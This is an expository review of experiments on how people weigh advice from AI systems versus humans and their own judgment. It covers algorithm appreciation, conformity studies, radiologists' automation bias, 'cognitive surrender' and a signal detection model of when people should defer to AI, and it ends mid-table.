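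These distinctions matter for yes/no decisions, where nobody can answer halfway between "fracture" and "no fracture". A radiographer whose confidence in a fracture falls from 95% to 60% after seeing the AI's answer has given the advice considerable weight, and would have needed only a little more persuading to switch. But the recorded answer is still "fracture". If the AI was right, this counts as a missed correction, just as it would for a colleague who never looked at the advice.

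### Whether people discount machines more than people

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Many researchers had long believed that people distrust algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. They gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's chart position (0.37 and 0.21) and predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected the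 opposite.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underuse it. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues said that the advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 participants. People gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24, when it should have been about 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice 0.34, when it should have been close to 1 (by the formula above, the average of 314 independent estimates should get a weight of 314/315). The shortfall was about 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

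People's reputation for distrusting algorithms comes partly from experiments in which they had to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. When Logg and colleagues gave people this choice, 66% based their bonus on the algorithm's estimate, compared with 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate. Some people who would choose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's apparently still prefer their own. No one in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In earlier work that Logg and colleagues discuss, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative.

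Newer studies use AI systems that people know from daily life. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate how much of each of 30 news articles was written by a human rather than an early language model. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student. The two sources were almost equally accurate, but the students gave ChatGPT a weight of 0.592 and their peers 0.326. ChatGPT was only slightly more accurate than the students' own initial estimates, which would justify a weight a little above 0.5. The students discounted their peers' estimates, but there is little sign that they discounted ChatGPT's.

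In additional sessions in 2025, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505, and a separate group gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.551. The linguists, who were not paid for accuracy, gave slightly less accurate advice than ChatGPT, so the students seem to have responded to the title "expert" rather than to the quality of the estimates.

Other recent results are mixed. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no general preference for AI over peers in numerical estimation. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people making geopolitical forecasts tended to choose advisers that combined human and algorithmic input, but revised their forecasts by similar amounts whichever source they chose. At the 2026 symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their work, another talk reported that people favored algorithmic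 advice. Taken together, the experiments give little reason to think that ordinary people discount a machine's advice more than another person's, at least before they have seen the machine fail.

Professionals may give algorithmic advice less weight than lay people do. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, and this group gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants, who had relied on the advice more.

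### When the AI's answer is far away

The size of a disagreement also affects how people respond. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions, with advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were. When the AI's rating was further from their initial estimate, participants revised by more, but they moved a smaller share of the distance towards the AI's rating.

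People can move more points toward distant advice while giving it less weight. In an invented example, a person who rates a company at 50 and sees 60 from the AI might settle on 55, a move of 5 points and a weight of 0.5. If the AI's rating were 90, the same person might settle on 62, a move of 12 points but a weight of only 0.3. Whether the person appears to yield more or less to distant advice therefore depends on the measure.

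Yaniv had found something similar with historical dates, though mainly among the students who knew more. In one study, these students gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was about 24 years from their own estimate and 0.17 when it was about 94 years away, so they moved roughly 8 and 16 years. In Fu and Hanaki's analysis, a wider gap made students more likely to use the advice at all, but those who used it moved a smaller fraction of the way.

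Whether people are wrong to discount advice that is far from their own answer depends on what they know about the adviser. When two answers are far apart, at least one is badly wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. Someone who remembers working through the problem carefully may reasonably suspect a stranger's answer. But if the adviser is an AI with a better record than the person, the large error is more likely to be the person's own. Discounting distant advice then does the most harm when the person's error is largest.

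In the credit-rating studies, participants' initial estimates also moved closer to the AI's over the three sessions, and *The Confidence Equation*, a summary of the research, reports that their overall accuracy improved. They may have learned from the AI's earlier ratings even while they discounted its current one. The weight of advice would not capture this learning, because it measures only movement from the initial estimate.

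### Why people hold on to their answers

Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the reasons for an adviser's. Someone who remembers three facts that point to 1905 sees only a number from the adviser. This would explain why students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less), since they could presumably recall more evidence.

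Morin and colleagues doubt that this explanation is complete. They describe experiments in which experimenters falsely told people that an estimate was their own earlier answer. People still gave the estimate too much weight, even though they had no reasons of their own for it. This result also counts against the idea that an initial number merely acts as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it, because an anchor should have the same effect however it is labelled.

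People do seem to treat an estimate differently when it is their own. In Soll and Mannes (2011), *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's. They had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases, so they did not lack the skill to average.

Overconfidence may help explain why people keep their own answer too often, but overrating themselves relative to other people cannot be the only reason they refuse advice from a machine. Logg and colleagues found that people were more confident in their own estimates than in a fellow participant's, although nothing suggested that their own were better. The same people were, on average, even more confident in the algorithm, yet a third of them chose their own estimate over it.

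People may also keep their answer because changing it can mean admitting an error or redoing work. Yaniv doubts that commitment to an earlier decision explains the results on historical dates, and students who answer such questions on a computer for small bonuses have little to lose by changing their minds. A doctor who has already told a patient the diagnosis has more to lose, so laboratory experiments may understate this cause.

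### When ignoring advice is reasonable

Some researchers reply that discounting advice looks irrational only in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows that the advice is honest and about as good as the participant's own judgment. In everyday life, advisers can be incompetent or have something to gain. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that evolution and culture may have favored general caution because trusting too easily can have very bad consequences.

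Jaquiery tested whether people adjust this caution to an adviser's motives. In a small experiment, 17 people estimated dates with help from two advisers. The instructions said that the first would always give the best advice it could and that the second might sometimes try to mislead them, but the same procedure generated both advisers' answers. Even when participants judged the advice to be honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the second adviser (0.48) than from the first (0.67). The advice was wrong by about 8 years on average and participants' initial answers by 19, so the earlier formula would justify a weight of roughly 0.85. Participants may therefore have underused even the adviser they trusted.

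Doubts about competence can also be justified, as an older example from medicine suggests. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) found that radiologists dismissed correct prompts from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If such a program marks 400 areas and only 10 are cancers, a radiologist who dismisses every mark without looking again will be right 97.5% of the time but will miss every cancer that only the program had found. The habit is sensible on average because most marks are wrong, so better software may help as much as more open-minded radiologists.

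Morin and colleagues raise a more general objection to the defense. A person who believes they are better informed than others can reasonably treat disagreement as a sign that the others are wrong, but this does not explain why people would believe they are better informed about a subject on which they have no special knowledge.

An AI with a stated accuracy offers a cleaner test because people have much less reason to doubt its competence and no obvious reason to suspect its motives. Vodrahalli and colleagues told all participants that the advice was 80% accurate. The participants' initial accuracy averaged between 66% and 73%, depending on the task. Yet they moved the marker noticeably in only 34% to 54.5% of their responses to AI advice.

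Those percentages exaggerate the problem because they include cases where the advice agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change their answer. Accuracy is a better measure of the loss. Participants' accuracy after AI advice was between about 74% and 79%. If the advice was as accurate as stated, always following it would have added roughly another one to six percentage points. The source label also mattered, although the stated accuracy was the same for both sources, so participants evidently kept relying on their own ideas about what computers and people are good at.

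Some of their refusals were probably correct. If a person's errors and the AI's are independent, someone who disagrees with an 80% accurate AI on a yes/no question should keep their answer when they are more than 80% sure of it, and otherwise switch. A person who is right 70% of the time overall can justifiably be more than 80% sure of some answers. But people who are told the AI's accuracy still have to judge their own, and someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep wrong answers even if they follow this rule.

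## The view that people give way to the AI too often

People who misjudge their own accuracy can also give up right answers. Someone who is right 90% of the time but feels only 60% sure will, by the same rule, switch whenever an 80% accurate AI disagrees. If their errors are independent, about 69% of those switches will replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the second view, people often give up right answers like this, mainly because a machine has contradicted them.

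The best argument for taking this view seriously is that the person is there to catch the AI's errors. A hospital has a radiologist check an AI's readings because the AI is sometimes wrong. If the AI is right on 95 of every 100 scans, the radiologist can improve on it only in the other five. A radiologist who gives way on those five makes the final readings no more accurate than the AI's own, however many of the radiologist's errors the AI corrects.

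Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). A harmful revision is an error of commission. Errors of omission may not appear in before-and-after counts, because the person may never have formed a right answer to give up.

People give way to the AI *too often* only if they would do better by giving way less, or if a new error does much more harm than a correction does good. Giving up some right answers doesn't prove this by itself, because anyone who defers to an AI more accurate than they are will give some up and still get more answers right overall.

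### Giving up an obvious answer

Long before computers gave advice, psychologists were studying how people abandon right answers. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight people who were working for him and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, and the student, who sat near the end, heard most of their answers before giving one.

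The 123 students went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of these answers. About a quarter of them never did, while some did so nearly every time. Students gave a wrong answer 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities had little further effect. When one partner answered truthfully, students made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group.

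Asch's students recorded no initial answer, so the right answers they gave up can't be counted directly. But people who judge these lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time, which means that almost every error in the experiment replaced a right answer the student would have given alone.

In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly decided they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected the group was wrong but went along anyway. Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

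*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes informational influence, which leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which leads them to conform to what others expect, whether or not they think the others are right. Someone who yields to an AI because they think it probably knows better will yield less after learning that it performs badly. Someone who yields to avoid standing out may need privacy, or a boss who doesn't mind disagreement, to stick with their own answer.

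To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Some sat with three of the experimenters' accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw lights that supposedly showed the answers of three other students. Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's, on an unsigned sheet they would throw away or a signed sheet they would hand in. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students followed the group's error.

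| | No written answer | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Hiding the students from each other lowered their average number of errors only from 7.08 to 5.92. Informational influence is the obvious explanation for many of the remaining errors, though some students hadn't understood that their answers were anonymous. Normative influence could still be powerful. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theater tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, students behind partitions made an average of 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as without the prize. Seven of those 15 students mentioned an obligation to the others without being asked.

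Writing an answer down first cut the errors by about three quarters. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to a normative pressure to stick to one's own judgment. In another variation, students wrote on a pad and erased each answer after the round, so nobody else could see it. This also reduced errors, but less than the signed sheet did. Part of the effect might simply be that students who had to write something down had to look properly at the lines before the others answered.

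Deutsch and Gerard's students were less likely to give way to a group after writing down their own answers. If recording an initial answer strengthens people's resistance to an AI as much, most experiments on AI advice, which ask for an initial answer, understate how often people give way to an AI that shows its answer from the start. But the students were almost always right on their own, so the experiment can't show whether people who write down a wrong answer are equally likely to keep it.

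### Conformity to a machine

Because people have no reason to feel embarrassed in front of a program, it would be reasonable to expect an AI to have only informational influence on them. Liel and Zalmanson tested this with simple image-classification tasks that crowd workers could do perfectly without help, so an AI could teach them very little.

Even so, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023) reports that workers in three studies with 1,085 participants followed plainly wrong algorithmic recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. They followed the same recommendations less often when they came from people. As with Asch's lines, it matters little whether the workers had recorded an initial answer, because they could do the tasks perfectly alone. A wrong answer that matches the AI's therefore almost certainly replaced a right one.

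Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, trace part of this to normative pressure, which they measured as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. They think the pressure comes from the standing of algorithms in workplaces and society, which may make workers feel they need an excuse to overrule the system. But discomfort explained only part of the effect, and people paid by the task also save effort by copying an answer. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life. Either explanation could account for this, and it suggests that crowd workers may give in more easily than a doctor treating a patient.

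In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of cases when an AI disagreed and in 11.3% when another person did. People who saw no second answer changed their answers about 4% of the time, so second thoughts alone explain few of these changes.

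Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. People switched in 31.8% of disagreements when they saw human answers labeled as AI, and in 16.8% when they saw the AI's answers labeled as human. Most of the difference therefore came from what people believed about the source.

Their belief was barely justified. The AI had learned from the judgments of an earlier group of participants. That group was right about 63% of the time, and the AI about 66%. If the later participants were as good as the earlier ones, the AI was right in only slightly more than half of the disagreements. Unless people could tell when the AI was right, nearly half of their switches would have been harmful revisions. Switching blindly at a rate of 33% to an AI that is three percentage points more accurate would have raised overall accuracy by only one point.

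The more worrying result concerns the initial answers themselves. The AI leaned towards "sad", an exaggerated version of a slight lean in the answers it had learned from. Before meeting it, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad, which was close to the true figure of 50%. In the last block of trials with the AI they called 61.4% sad *before* seeing its answer. A count of harmful revisions misses this completely. Once people have absorbed the AI's error, they agree with it from the start, and there is no disagreement left to count. (The same process can help. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.)

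### When several AIs agree

Asch's effect needed a group, since a single opponent hardly moved anyone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested for a similar effect with panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 yes/no predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation, then answered again.

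The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The experimenters planted no errors. The participants' initial accuracy averaged 64%.

Panel size did not significantly affect how often people switched. With a single AI, they switched in 33% to 54% of disagreements, depending on the subject, far above the 3.6% in Asch's experiment when one person disagreed. The rate was probably higher because these questions were hard, and someone who expects to be wrong about a third of the time has good reason to listen to even one adviser.

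Agreement within the panel mattered much more. The next table gives the average rates for panels of three. A switch to the majority's answer counts as a switch to the AI.

| Prediction | Panel | Switch rate | Correction rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 28% | 31% | 75% |
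| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 35% | 37% | 65% |

When one AI on the panel dissented, people switched answers about half as often. This saved many right answers but also prevented many corrections. On income, when the panel was unanimous, people corrected 90% of their errors if the panel was right and gave up 79% of their right answers if it was wrong. On the other two subjects, they gave up right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones. Such small differences mean little because each participant saw few unanimous panels that were wrong, but there is no sign that people could tell a mistaken consensus from a correct one.

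Panels of five produced a similar pattern. Switch rates ran from 65% to 88% when all five agreed, from 38% to 74% with one dissenter, and from 21% to 30% when the panel split three to two.

Following a consensus was still sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority answer in a two-to-one split. Tsuchiya and Baba's models had learned from the same data, so their errors were surely not independent, but unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. After seeing a unanimous panel of three, participants predicted reoffending and dating more accurately. Their accuracy didn't change on income, where they had already done well. Low retention rates went together with better or equal accuracy, so they don't alone show that people gave way too often.

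The evidence for normative influence is weak, although Tsuchiya and Baba believe that both kinds of influence were at work, and one participant wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along". On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AIs stayed between 1.1 and 1.6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. In a second study, giving three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to how often people switched. The participants seem mostly to have treated agreement among the AIs as evidence that the AIs were right.

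### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

The best-known medical evidence for this view comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, a training set that gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

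Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average (Radiological Society of North America, 2023), did so for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

These falls are large, but they don't measure harmful revisions, because the radiologists didn't first read the images unaided. The higher figure in each pair includes cases they would have got wrong without a right suggestion. The gap of 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, in proportions that depend on how well these radiologists would have done alone.

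The following table shows this calculation for three assumed levels of unaided accuracy. The figures rest on three further assumptions: both sets of mammograms were equally hard, right advice never misled anyone, and nobody who would have been wrong alone chose the right category after wrong advice.

| Unaided accuracy (assumed) | Implied correction rate | Implied retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 66% |
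| 50% | 59% | 40% |
| 70% | 32% | 28% |

The two published figures are consistent with radiologists keeping two thirds of their right answers, but also with their keeping little more than a quarter. If the inexperienced group had lost no right answers, they would have been right only about 20% of the time without the AI, which is hard to believe of people who read these images as part of their job. So wrong suggestions very probably made them give up some right answers, but the experiment can't show how many.

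Some of the harm may happen before a reader has formed any answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, down from 71%. The radiologists also looked at the images less closely in those cases. A radiologist whose eyes never settle on a tumor makes an error of omission rather than abandoning a right answer. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's marks would largely prevent such errors.

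### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Most experiments force people to choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can often decline to give one. A doctor who admits to being unsure, for example, may order another test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, because the AI model they used got these questions wrong almost every time.

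In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically made little difference. In an experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, although the advice was nearly always wrong.

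Participants recorded no initial answer, but the researchers had randomly assigned some people to work without the AI, and their answers show roughly how the others would have answered without it. In the fourth experiment, people who were not paid for accuracy answered about 28% of questions correctly if they worked without the AI and 11% if they worked with it.

People declined to answer 32% of the questions without AI and 2% with it, so wrong answers must have risen from about 40% to 87% of all questions. Of that 47-point increase, 17 points correspond to lost right answers and 30 to cases in which people would otherwise have said they didn't know. A table that sorts initial answers only into right and wrong leaves out this second group.

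Financial incentives helped a little. When people with access to the AI gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted it less often and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentives but no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with egocentric discounting. One reason may be that their participants often had no opinion of their own. Yaniv's students had written down a date and could remember why they chose it. Someone who has no idea what color a turtle was has nothing to weigh against the AI's answer and cannot tell that it is wrong.

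### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, go further and argue that people who consult an AI often stop reasoning altogether, which they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish this from using a tool such as a calculator for part of a task, where the person still does the thinking. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they tie to particular errors in response to automated tools.

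Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants did not record an initial answer before consulting the chatbot.

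In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the 14.3-point fall is a fair estimate of the net loss of right answers. That loss equals 31% of the answers people would have got right alone. The 25.2-point gain from right advice equals 46% of the answers they would have got wrong.

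In the same study, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time, but many of them would probably have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was one that tempts people even without AI, and more than half of the answers given without any AI were wrong. The people who chose to ask for help may also have found the puzzles hardest.

Accuracy figures also can't show whether anyone stopped thinking, because a person might consider the chatbot's explanation and find it convincing. In the third experiment, when participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, they rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. They also accepted right answers slightly more often. At least some of them could evaluate the advice when they had a reason to and could see the results.

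If surrender happens the way Shaw and Nave describe, the three-step procedure is poorly suited to detecting it, because people who have to answer first have already done the reasoning that surrender would have replaced. Supporters of the second view can fairly say that a low switch rate in such an experiment doesn't guarantee that someone who opens a chatbot before thinking about the question will judge independently.

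### Whether planted errors exaggerate the harm

In many of these experiments, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good AI's would be. They were wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Critics can object that we can learn little from such results about how people respond to an AI that is usually right.

The objection is correct about the totals. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, and the results work out to about 126 errors corrected and 72 right answers lost per 1,000 puzzles. If the chatbot had been wrong 5% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have corrected about 239 errors and lost about 7 right answers. Even if they had given up every right answer on the 50 puzzles the chatbot got wrong, they would have lost only about 23. People who can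 solve 46% of the puzzles alone would do best to accept everything a 95% accurate chatbot told them. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

But retention rates might fall as the AI's accuracy rises, because a machine that is rarely wrong gives its users little practice at catching errors and good reason to stop looking for them. Tsuchiya and Baba's results, which involved no planted errors, hint at this. Unanimous panels deserved more trust than split ones, and when a unanimous panel of three was wrong, people kept only 21% to 42% of their right answers, compared with 60% to 75% when the panel was split. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

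Planted errors can also differ in kind from an AI's natural errors. People often make the natural errors themselves, so they have fewer right answers to give up when they follow the AI. If an experimenter attaches a wrong category to an easy mammogram, a reader may give up a correct answer in a way that might seldom happen in a clinic, though the error should also be easier to notice on an easy image.

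Field evidence is more reassuring than the laboratory results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). They should have been more common if radiologists had been dismissing many cancers they would otherwise have caught. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with weak designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

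However, the trial compared whole workflows and did not track individual changes of mind. A program that finds many extra cancers can raise the total detected even if some women miss a diagnosis that a radiologist working alone would have made.

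## The view that the fault lies in telling right advice from wrong

According to the third view, urging people to switch to the AI's answer more or less often only replaces one kind of error with the other. In the thousand-question example, someone who switches at random abandons seven right answers for every twelve errors they correct, whether they switch in 20% of disagreements or 60%.

To avoid trading corrected errors for new ones, people have to switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Supporters of the third view think that this difference is small for most people, and that this is why a person with an AI so often does worse than the AI alone.

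### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory comes from research on perception. A listener trying to hear a faint tone in noise can report more of the real tones just by saying "yes" more often, but will then also report tones that weren't there. The theory separates how well the listener hears from how readily they say "yes".

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. The signal is an error by the AI, and a good supervisor reports real errors without raising too many false alarms. Unfair outputs count as errors too, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many of them the supervisor caught. Others had already applied the theory to simpler aids. For example, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision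 aids* (2020) cites Sorkin's model of computer-assisted detection.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to disagreements. They count adopting the AI's opposing answer as a hit if that answer is right and as a false alarm if it is wrong. The hit rate is therefore the correction rate, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the retention rate.

In the model, whenever the AI disagrees, the person forms an impression of how likely the AI is to be right. Right advice tends to make a stronger impression than wrong advice, but both vary from case to case, so some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. The model represents the impressions made by right and wrong advice as overlapping bell curves of equal width. The person switches to the AI's answer when the impression is stronger than their threshold.

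Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the point midway between them. (In the earlier accuracy formula, c stood for the correction rate.) A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c that they tend to accept it. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

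d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The careful person in the thousand-question example corrected 50% of errors and gave up 20% of right answers, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. Schemmer and colleagues' participants corrected 29.6% of errors and gave up 28.1% of right answers, which gives a similar c of 0.56 but a d′ of only 0.04.

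If people were shown two disagreements, one in which the AI is right and one in which it is wrong, and asked which is which, the careful person would answer correctly 72% of the time, according to the model. The people judging hotel reviews would do so 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The model also gives the best place for the threshold if both kinds of error are equally costly:

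Best c = ln(disagreements where the AI is wrong ÷ disagreements where the AI is right) ÷ d′

When the two numbers are equal, the best c is zero. When the AI is right more often, the best c is negative, so the person should lean towards accepting its advice. When the numbers differ, a smaller d′ moves the best c further from zero. Someone who can hardly tell good advice from bad should follow whichever is usually right, the AI or their own judgement.

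Any two rates between 0% and 100% produce a d′ and a c, so calculating these values can't confirm that people compare impressions with a threshold or that the two curves are equally wide. The calculation only describes the two rates in a way that separates skill from willingness.

That separation can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares an AI that recommends answers with one designed around testing hypotheses. People were about equally accurate with both, but they required less evidence before deciding when the AI recommended answers.

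In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, agreement among the three AIs on a panel also made people consistently readier to switch, but not consistently better at choosing when to switch. By the formulas above, c was between 0.7 and 1.2 lower for unanimous panels than for split ones on all three subjects, while d′ was higher for unanimous panels on income (0.48, against 0.15) and lower on reoffending and dating.

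### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues applied the model to 41,809 decisions made by 1,229 people in earlier experiments. The ten datasets cover skin cancer (two), growths in the bowel (two), reviews of beers, books and hotels, news headlines, deepfake videos and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with people in about a third of cases.

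When the AI disagreed with people, they rejected 80% of its wrong answers, but they also rejected 66% of its right answers, adopting the other 34%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and are also too reluctant to take advice.

Berger and colleagues had to infer some of these rates. In six datasets, the same people answered with and without the AI, so changes of mind could be counted directly. In the other four, on headlines and on beer, book and hotel reviews, different people worked with and without it, so Berger and colleagues compared the two groups case by case. These four datasets supply nearly half of the decisions. If, for example, 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI about a headline and only 28% of the advised group did, then 12 of every 40 people who would have disagreed seem to have switched to the AI's answer, a rate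 of 30%.

Berger and colleagues set the adoption rate to zero in two cases. The first was when nobody in the unaided group disagreed with the AI, which lowers the average even though there was nobody to persuade. The second was when the advised group had moved away from the AI's answer, which raises the average because the rate would otherwise have been negative. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

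The 80% figure also depends on what counts as wrong advice. In the headline experiment, the AI was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues, like the original researchers, treated "unsure" as wrong. Continuing to believe a true headline when the AI is unsure is presumably easier than doing so when the AI calls it false, so the 80% may somewhat overstate how well people resist wrong advice.

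The study's main purpose was to test a different arrangement, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie if they disagree. Berger and colleagues simulated this by combining answers that people had given without AI. The arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

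The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. They knew nothing of the AI's advice, yet they separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the people who received the advice and could reconsider their answers (d′ of 0.48, compared with 0.43 from the advice recipients' pooled rates). Most of the tie-breakers' advantage came from siding with the AI more often (c of −0.31, compared with 0.63).

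### What happens in 100 cases

The pooled figures are easier to judge as counts. In 100 cases, the AI disagrees and is right in 21, and disagrees and is wrong in 13. (Rounding explains why these add up to slightly more than a third.)

| | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches | 7.1 errors corrected | 2.6 new errors |
| Person keeps initial answer | 13.9 missed corrections | 10.4 right answers kept |

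The net gain is about 4.5 right answers. Switching in every disagreement would have gained 8, so a person with the AI's advice does worse than the AI alone. Switching at random in 29% of disagreements, as often as people did, would have gained 2.3, so people's ability to tell right advice from wrong nearly doubled their gain.

Someone who always told right advice from wrong would gain all 21 right answers, about 16.5 more than people actually gain. If people kept their d′ of 0.43 but moved their threshold to the best place, which is −1.12 by the formula, they would switch in 87% of disagreements, correcting 19.1 errors and making 10.6 new ones, for a net gain of 8.5. By this estimate, caution accounts for about 4 of the missing right answers and poor discrimination for the remaining 12.5.

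The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of discrimination.

| d′ | Chance of picking the right advice from a pair | Net gain at the observed c (0.63) | Net gain at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|
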